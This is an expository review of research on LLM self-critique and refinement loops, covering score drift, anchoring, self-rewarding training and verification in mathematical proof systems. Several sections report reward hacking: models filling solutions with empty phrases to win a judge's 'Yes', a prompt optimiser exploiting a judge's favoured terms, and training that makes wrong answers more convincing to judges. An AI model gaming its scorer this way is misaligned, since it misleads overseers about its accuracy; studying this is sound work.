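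Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. Even the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, ended 15–25% short of that level on AIME 2024 and 3–8% short on hard science questions. Jiang and colleagues sorted Claude's remaining errors and found that most came from failing to apply clear and accurate feedback, and fewer from bad feedback.

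The content of the critique did help. The open model Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (73.3%) with detailed feedback, and 14 when told only that its answer was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options even after feedback that these were wrong, although they could have found the answer by trying each remaining option in turn.

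Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of this resistance to feedback and ruled out overconfidence, the complexity of the reasoning and the model's familiarity with the subject. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the answers more random and rejecting repeats of earlier wrong answers raised accuracy, but not to the level the models would have reached if they had fully used the feedback.

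Later models may use feedback better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a large model fixed 70% of naturally occurring problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. If a critic found 70% of the faults in a set of drafts and the generator fixed 89% of those, the loop would repair about 62% of all the faults, before counting any damage from false alarms.

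A model can both give way to a wrong rebuttal and resist a correct critique, because the two tests involved different tasks. Kim and Khashabi's rebuttals named an alternative answer, so the model could adopt it without further work. Jiang and colleagues hid the answer, so the model had to turn an explanation of its mistake into a new solution. A loop whose critic proposes a specific answer may therefore change more answers than one whose critic only explains the error, and it may also introduce more wrong answers when the critic is mistaken.

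## Studies over many rounds: how scores drift from quality

In a loop of five or ten rounds, each revision builds on the last, including its mistakes. Score drift is a change in the loop's scores without a matching change in quality, as judged from outside the loop.

A score can rise because the answers have improved or because of selection on noise, in which the loop keeps versions whose scores happen to be too high. In anchoring, an earlier score in the prompt pulls the next one toward it. In reward hacking, also called exploitation of the scorer, the generator produces something the scorer overrates.

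### College essays with human ratings

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran the clearest test, though on models that are now old. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10, overall and on grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote it. The new version replaced the old one even if it scored lower.

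The author saw either one or three earlier rounds, and so did the judge, which gives four combinations. With 23 essays in each, every model produced 92 series of six essays (the original and five rewrites). Pan and colleagues compared three sets of scores:

- The online judge worked inside the loop. It saw earlier essays and feedback, and the author used its comments.
- The offline judge was the same model, but it saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, and had no influence on later versions.
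- The human raters were 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody saw two essays from the same series.

GPT-3.5's online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the judge's scores levelled off while the human scores fell. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept rising. On the others, the human scores stalled after one rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays rose.

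The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, even though it was the same model scoring the same essays. The inflation therefore seems to have depended on the conversation as well as the text. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, drifted toward essays that both misjudged, but this alone would not explain the offline judge's scores.

The gap between online and human scores was significant only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The amount of context cannot explain this, because the gap was not significant when one role saw three rounds and the other saw one. Anchoring doesn't explain it easily either, since the judge saw earlier feedback in all four settings. With only 23 essays per setting, chance could also make the gap significant in one setting and not in another.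 The finding about matching contexts needs to be repeated with more essays before anyone designs a loop around it.

### Ten rounds of translation

Xu and colleagues measured drift with two statistics. One is the bias described earlier, the model's score minus the true score, averaged over all answers. The other, distance skewness, measures how lopsided these scoring errors are around zero:

distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

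Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the errors on two answers, and both sums run over every ordered pair, including each answer paired with itself. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if they are all the same non-zero number. Some made-up errors on three answers show why both statistics are useful:

| Errors | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|
| +4, 0, −4 | 0 | 0 |
| +6, −3, −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
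| +6, +2, −2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| +4, +4, +4 | 4 | 1 |

In the second row, the absolute differences total 36 and the absolute sums total 48, so the skewness is 1 − 36/48, or 0.25. The bias is zero even though the model badly overrates one answer.

Xu and colleagues ran ten rounds of revision on translations from Yoruba to English, using the 25-point scale described earlier. One graduate student rated 50 examples from before the first revision and after the tenth.

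| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |

The human ratings did not measurably improve, so the growth in bias came from the models' own scores. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it started close to the maximum of 25.

A loop can improve answers and inflate their scores at the same time. On another task, writing a text that uses about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 included every concept in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% by the fifth round. Its estimate of its own progress rose much faster, and the real gains then stopped.

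The translations also became more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic metric. To test whether the models simply favor their own style, Xu and colleagues had them paraphrase 100 translations by an outside system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. Paraphrasing alone, without critique or repeated revision, raised the bias of all three models, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models scored them as better.

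A larger model and the external error reports described earlier both reduced the bias. With Llama 2, the bias levelled off after the fifth round for the 70-billion-parameter model but kept growing for the two smaller ones. The error reports also improved the translations, but they relied on correct translations, which a working system would not have.

These experiments and the essay study probably found different kinds of score inflation. Xu and colleagues' scorer saw only the latest translation, so earlier scores could not anchor it. But their loop kept a revision only if its score improved, which favours revisions that scored well by chance. Pan and colleagues' loop kept every rewrite, so such selection cannot explain its inflated scores.

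### Newer models on tasks a program can check

Few studies have repeated these experiments on current models with human raters. Researchers more often use tasks that a program can check. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. The same model scored each version from 0 to 100, listed its errors and revised it, seven times in all. A separate program, whose results were not fed back into the loop, compared every version with a reference table and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

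FinTabNet has tables from company reports, and OmniDocBench has tables from many kinds of documents. Kim compared several ways of choosing one of the eight versions. The figures are the average change in similarity from the first version.

| Choice | FinTabNet (476 tables) | OmniDocBench (272 tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random version | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest score, earliest version if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
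| Highest score, latest version if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Perfect choice | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The loop often produced a better table than the first one, but the scores did not reliably identify it. On FinTabNet, the rule for breaking ties mattered more than the scores. Ties were common, and choosing the earliest version helped because quality tended to fall from round to round. Accepting a revision only when its score was much higher did not help there, and no revision met the margins that avoided harm.

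Noise is a large part of the problem. When the judge scored the same version three times at the minimum randomness setting, all three scores matched only 68.6% of the time. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic rescored smaller sets of FinTabNet versions and chose no better than chance.

Individual tables changed far more than the averages did. On OmniDocBench, 25.7% of tables got worse over the seven revisions and 20.6% got better. On FinTabNet, 11.8% lost more than 0.10.

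On 99 FinTabNet tables, quality fell by the same amount when Kim removed the feedback and only asked the model to improve the table, so bad feedback was not the main cause of the decline. Some of the decline came from how the model formatted section labels. The reference tables put these labels in an ordinary first cell, but the model tended to turn them into headers across the full width. Part of the measured loss is therefore a difference in formatting conventions. A reader might not mind that change, but Kim had no human ratings to check this.

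In a larger test without feedback, severe losses on FinTabNet fell from 3.6% of tables to 0.8% when the model was told to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it, but average quality didn't improve. The average loss from unrestricted rewriting was much smaller in these later runs, so the first experiment's larger decline may not be typical.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found more favourable results for a judge that only decides when to stop. It compared a loop that kept rewriting answers with one in which a judge checked each rewrite. The judge made little difference in the first one or two rounds but helped more later, when unchecked rewriting sometimes made answers worse. However, GPT-4 decided which answers were better, so the result depends on another model's ratings.

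### How an earlier score pulls the next one

Many loops leave the previous score in the prompt when they ask for the next one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how the earlier score affects the next one by holding the text fixed. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight other models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

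The judge received either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or a note giving an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. They repeated each combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, which gave 185,271 usable scores.

The table compares the full note with no history. Cohen's d is the change in score divided by the typical spread of scores.

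| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
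| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to 0.00) | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them barely. The two increases in acceptance were within the margin of error. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

A small shift in score matters most near the acceptance threshold. If GPT-4.1 would score an answer 4.2 in a fresh context, a drop of 0.41 lowers the score to about 3.8, and the loop sends back an answer it would otherwise have accepted. The rejection adds another low score to the history, and the next revision may make the answer worse.

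The value of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the note was present, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

Changing the prompt did not remove the effect on that summary. The score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and 0.63 with a request to reason through each criterion.

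The researchers also used messages that people had sorted into three categories for a company's compliance checks. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an earlier model had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them with no history and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. On 219 messages that the earlier model had classified correctly, a wrong label in the history lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning did help here. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present.

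These experiments used only low earlier scores, so they do not test whether a high score raises the next one. The note also contained an attempt number, which may account for some of the effect. Anchoring alone does not explain a score that climbs round after round, since a pull toward earlier low scores would keep later ones down. The study's remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the scorer's prompt.

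### Scores that train the model

So far, scores have drifted from quality without any change to the model itself. When developers use a loop's scores to train the model, errors can carry over into every later answer. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this kind of training. As Xu and colleagues describe the method, a model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and developers train it on the best ones. Kim lists the paper among studies in which rewards from a model judge improved instruction following.

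Xu and colleagues tested the selection step without the training. Mixtral's bias rose from 12.4 with a single translation to 18.5 when the model chose the best of 32 by its own scores. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose more, as mentioned earlier. A model trained on such choices would learn from many answers that it had overrated.

Repetition can then magnify a small preference. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes earlier theory in which a model repeatedly retrained on answers chosen by a single reward concentrates on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose one style of answer is twice as likely to be kept as any other, and each new model reproduces the kept mixture exactly. The odds of that style then double with each round of retraining. If it starts at 1% of answers, it makes up 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten, whether or not the answers are correct.

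Training on a model's own judgements can still produce real gains. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter judge of answers about images for four rounds, without human labels. Its results on two outside benchmarks improved by about 10% on average in the first round and 3% in each later round. These gains are evidence of improvement because the judge's own scores did not decide the benchmark results.

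Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed improvement and then collapse with the same method. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without an answer key. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from an answer key.

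With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. Both patterns made the model more likely to output "Yes" when scoring a wrong solution.

Averaging the verdicts of the model being trained and three others (from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the training questions did prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and fell only slightly when it was 1%.

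Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Training compares solutions to the same problem, and once the model has learned to get "Yes" for almost anything, the solutions' rewards barely differ. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 give rewards only 0.04 apart. If the evaluator is given the correct answer and assigns 0.99 to a right solution and 0.01 to a wrong one, the rewards differ by 4.6, over 100 times as much. With these made-up numbers, if 1% of the questions had known answers, they would influence training about as much as all the others together.

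### Errors that become more convincing

A reward can rise because the judge has become more lenient or because the answers fool it more often. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) distinguished these causes by keeping a copy of the original judge. A Qwen3-4B model answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. It judged its answers without an answer key and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected.

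The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. On a sample of 128 problems, the unchanged original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the inflation disappeared.

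Other judges, which had played no part in the training, were also fooled more often on the full test set:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Using the agreement of all three models as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A panel of different models may catch more ordinary mistakes than one model, but that advantage can shrink when a generator trains against the panel.

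A judge can overstate the generator's accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, even if it accepts everything. At 20% accuracy, the overstatement can reach 80 points. When Zhou let the generator reason, its accuracy was about 84%, and the overstatement after training was only 8.6 points. But high accuracy limits the overstatement only while it lasts. Rentschler and Roberts' model passed 90% accuracy before it collapsed, and each newly wrong answer increased the possible overstatement.

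When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma 3 12B, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

Selection alone can produce a similar gap. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B on programming problems, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points for the program it rated highest out of 16. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

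Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. The Qwen3-4B judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Training with a stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate, also kept false acceptances at about zero. Accuracy did not rise, because detecting wrong answers better does not improve the generator's ability to solve the problems.

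The remedy worked so well partly because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. On the medical images discussed earlier, a second attempt by the same model usually repeated the first mistake or was consistent with it. In Zhou's programming test, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overstatement rose from 59 to 64 points.

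A loop can also exploit a scorer without training the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge favoured certain technical terms, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a block of text full of them. Testing the judge beforehand might not have revealed its weaknesses, because it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code folders used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code projects.

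### Retraining on the model's own text

Some of the change in a trained loop may be unrelated to scores. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, repeatedly trained models on their own text without having them score it. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B continued news articles, and a classifier measured what share of the continuations leaned politically right, where 50% would be an even split.

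Each generation received a smaller share of left-leaning articles, to imitate users leaving a service that suits them poorly. A control used the same changing mixture but trained on the real continuations.

| Measure | Start | After three generations, real text | After three generations, the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning continuations | 55.9% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Text quality (0 to 3) | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.25 |
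| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.2% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

The changing mixture alone raised the right-leaning share by about 4 points. Training on the model's own text added almost 12 more. When Wang and colleagues restarted each round of training from the original model instead of the latest one, the right-leaning share reached 64.9%. Keeping the original data and all earlier generations in the training set slowed the shift.

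Selection reduced the bias when it used outside information. In tests on a smaller model, Wang and colleagues generated four continuations per article and favoured those that were coherent and similar to the real continuation. They also sampled more from the disadvantaged group. On news, this worked better than keeping all the old data.

Experiments that train a model on the answers it scored highest need a comparable control, in which the model is trained on randomly chosen answers of its own. If the control model changes as much, the scores did not cause the change.

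### Measurements that separate the causes

Each explanation for a rising score predicts a different result when someone rates the answers again.

| Cause | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Humans or an answer key rate the first and last answers without knowing which is which | The last answers do better |
| Selection on noise | The same scorer rates the selected answers again, with the same information | The scores fall back |
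| Anchoring | The scorer rates the same answers with earlier scores removed or replaced at random | The scores change with the history |
| Exploitation | An unchanged copy of the scorer rates the answers without the history | The scores stay high but outside ratings do not |

Suppose a loop's average score rises from 6.0 to 9.0 in five rounds, while human raters give the first drafts 6.0 and the final answers 6.5. When the loop's scorer rates the final answers again, the average is 8.6 with the history in place and 7.5 without it.

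The 3-point rise has four parts. Real improvement accounts for 0.5 points, the difference between the human ratings. Selection on noise accounts for 0.4, because the scores fell from 9.0 to 8.6 on a second reading. The history added 1.1, the difference between 8.6 and 7.5. The remaining 1.0 comes from the scorer overrating the text even when given only the text.

That last point of overrating could come from selection alone, so it does not show that the generator learned to exploit the scorer. Selection can favour answers that the scorer consistently overrates as well as those it overrates by chance, and the consistent overrating remains on a second reading. To find out whether training made the generator more deceptive, researchers can use the same frozen judge to compare unselected wrong answers from before and after training, as Zhou did. Removing the whole history measures more than anchoring,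 because the scorer also loses the earlier drafts and comments. Changing only the earlier score isolates its effect.

Pan and colleagues' offline judge gave the third of these readings. It scored the essays without the history, and its scores agreed with those of the human raters. So nearly all the inflation in GPT-3.5's essay scores came from the history, rather than from essays the model would overrate even without it.

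Outside raters need to score the first drafts as well as the final answers. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs, each containing code recovered from a compiled program and a version that a model had cleaned up. Both usually preferred the cleaned-up version, and their rankings agreed well. The human rated it 1.25 points higher than the recovered code on overall usefulness, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large. Almost all of their disagreement was about the recovered code, so comparing their scores for only the cleaned-up versions would have missed it.

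## Reports from working systems in mathematics, science and software

Reports on working systems can show that a loop produces useful results, such as proofs that mathematicians accept, but they seldom show how much the critic contributed. A loop also lets the generator make more attempts and reason for longer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Few developers test this by running the same model with the same amount of computation but no critic. The best evidence comes from mathematics, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid and some developers have published how often their systems approved invalid proofs.

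### A proof loop for Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for such problems in which one model plays every role, without web search or other tools:

1. The model writes a proof. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and asks for partial results if the model can't find a complete proof.
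2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and almost always ran out on the first draft, so this step also gives it room to finish.
3. As verifier, the model goes through the proof step by step and writes a report of the problems, without trying to fix them. It labels each problem a critical error or a justification gap. If it finds a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it. If it finds a gap, it assumes that the step is true and checks the rest.
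4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model corrects the proof using the report, and the loop returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with an objection, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes verification five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

The verifier's prompt includes an example of a critical error, the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. The claim fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1.

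Huang and Yang ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, repeating the whole procedure as needed. The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each model. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, each of the same models wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one for human graders. The chosen proofs scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

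The baseline already involved choosing among many attempts, so a few extra attempts cannot explain the difference, but Huang and Yang did not give both systems equal computation. MathArena's graders marked the baseline, whereas Huang and Yang offer the full proofs as evidence for their own result. Their first runs with Gemini also included hints for two problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. Later runs solved both without hints but needed more computation.

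MathArena then ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the loop, which would have placed it 3rd among the 434 human participants, and 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd. This is strong evidence that the loop works. But the 36.8-point gain combines the effects of the verifier, the second round of reasoning and the repeated attempts, and MathArena did not test the extra computation without the verifier.

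Huang and Yang have not measured the verifier's error rate. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial. Requiring a proof to pass five checks in a row helps catch errors that the verifier misses by chance. Suppose that 90% of wrong proofs contain errors that each check has a 30% chance of missing, and the other 10% contain errors that the verifier never notices. One check would accept 37% of the wrong proofs. Requiring five would reduce this to about 10%, nearly all with errors that the verifier never notices. If each check also had a 10% chance of objecting to a correct proof, only 59% of correct proofs would pass all five. The rest would go back for a rewrite that might damage them.

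None of the three models solved Problem 6, which involves covering a grid with rectangular tiles. Gemini's attempt relied on the false claim that every tile must lie entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares.

### Training a model to judge its own proofs

Huang and Yang relied on prompts, whereas Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained the critic for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had found that when their generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

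The verifier's training data came from 17,503 contest problems. A model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to the mathematicians' score, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reason.

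The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. For responses in the required format, the verifier's reward became:

reward = (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the criticism

The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier rated the criticisms both for training and for measuring the improvement, so part of the rise could come from criticisms it overrates.

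Next, the generator learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The proof score here comes from the verifier. The table shows the reward if the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
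|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, but a far higher reward for a correct proof. It therefore does best by repairing the flaws it finds before it finishes.

The reward still measures agreement with the verifier, so a generator that misses the same errors as the verifier can receive full reward for a wrong proof that the generator rates as correct. Zhou's experiment in the previous section showed how training against a fixed judge can make wrong answers more convincing. Shao and colleagues instead kept retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. For each proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked the ones that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring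 analyses, the proof was labelled with their score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof was labelled 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and selected eight critiques of each, favouring those that reported problems. It then wrote a new proof from each of the 512 pairs of proof and critique. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a maximum of 16 times.

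Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it typically identified real flaws in its own work.

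This is limited but encouraging evidence, from only 24 problems, that the model's checks separate right proofs from wrong ones. The same model did all the writing and checking in this search, so a useful critic need not be a separate model. The model had been trained on expert judgements, so it received external feedback during training, as Gemini did under SCoRe, the method that trained it to correct itself.

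The paper doesn't establish how much the revision rounds contributed to the contest results. On 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist, average scores increased substantially as the limit on revisions rose to seven, but DeepSeek's own verifier gave those scores. It also scored the single-attempt comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since DeepSeek had trained the generator to satisfy this kind of verifier, expert grades would be better evidence.

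### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research mathematics. It has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel. In Google DeepMind's (2026) diagram, an answer that the verifier marks correct becomes the output. An answer with minor faults goes to the reviser, and one with critical flaws goes back to the generator to start again. The loop stops without an accepted answer if it reaches a preset limit.

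In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that the model identified flaws it had first missed once they separated its finished answer from the reasoning that produced it and added suitable prompts. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning can make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is. Another possibility is that training rewards models for guessing or bluffing.

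They also compared Aletheia with Deep Think using the same underlying model, which is closer to a fair test than most developers provide. On 30 Olympiad-style problems, human experts gave Aletheia a score of 93%, higher than Deep Think's score at every amount of computation tested, including amounts larger than Aletheia used. Aletheia also did better on a set of PhD-level exercises. It answered fewer than 60% of them, but more than 82% of its answers were correct. Aletheia differs from Deep Think in its prompts and reviser as well as its verifier, so the comparison measures the value of the whole loop.

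Problems without known answers are a harder test. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open and had mathematicians review every answer its verifier passed (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

| Stage | Number |
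|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

The other 12 answers were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. The verifier had accepted all 200 answers that the mathematicians could mark, but 68.5% of them were wrong. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was probably much lower. If, for illustration, Aletheia wrote one answer per problem and all 488 rejected answers were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. That is close to the 21% of wrong proof steps that GPT-5 accepted in Pandit and colleagues' tests. A verifier with that error rate can be valuable when most answers are right, but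 here correct answers were so rare that most of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The verifier still saved a great deal of work, since the team could not feasibly have reviewed answers to all 700 problems. A filter for human experts can be useful at an accuracy that would be unacceptable in a loop that publishes results without expert review.

Fifty answers were valid proofs that did not address the question Erdős meant to ask. Some problem statements contained transcription errors or omissions that made them too easy. More often, a technical term had several meanings, and Aletheia had not received the conventions listed on Bloom's site. In one case, the database entry matched Erdős's own statement, which was flawed. Feng and colleagues observed that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer.

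Checking the reasoning more carefully would not have caught these 50 answers, because a critic that reads the question the same way as the generator will find nothing wrong with the working, as with Christina's gift bags. Supplying the site's conventions, which neither the generator nor the verifier had, might have prevented some of the misreadings.

Of the 13 answers to the intended questions, five pointed to solutions already in the literature. Four more were proofs that Aletheia seems to have found independently, but earlier solutions turned up later. One of these problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese test for selecting Olympiad contestants. The other four answers were two apparently new solutions and two new partial ones. The experts considered none of these four substantial enough for a research paper on its own. The first version of the study counted five new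 results, but one turned out to have an earlier solution. Searching the literature and working out what each question meant took longer than checking the proofs.

Feng and colleagues later gave the 13 problems to Deep Think without Aletheia's loop. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice the computation per problem. This suggests that the loop helped, but the comparison overstates Aletheia's advantage because they chose problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think might also have solved some of the problems that Aletheia did not. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same random sample of the 700 problems.

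### A second test on research problems

FirstProof avoids some of these difficulties. It consists of ten problems from mathematicians' own research, with solutions they had not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia with newer underlying models. Both returned answers to the same six problems and none to the other four.

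According to most of the experts consulted, one version got four of its six answers right and the other got five. Together, the two versions solved all six problems, but only when experts picked the better answer on three of them. On one problem, only five of seven experts accepted the solution. The seven agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the solution had enough detail to publish after minor revisions.

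Nine of the 12 answers (75%) were therefore correct, compared with 31.5% of the Erdős answers if an answer counts as correct under any reading of the question. Aletheia's loop and models had both improved, and the problems were different, so the higher rate could have several causes.

Two of the three failures were unsound or incomplete proofs, and the third used an outdated meaning of a technical term. A final check by Gemini had flagged one of the failed proofs as needing repairs. The repaired version still had a critical flaw, because it applied a rule for a quantity called the Euler characteristic without showing that the conditions for the rule were met.

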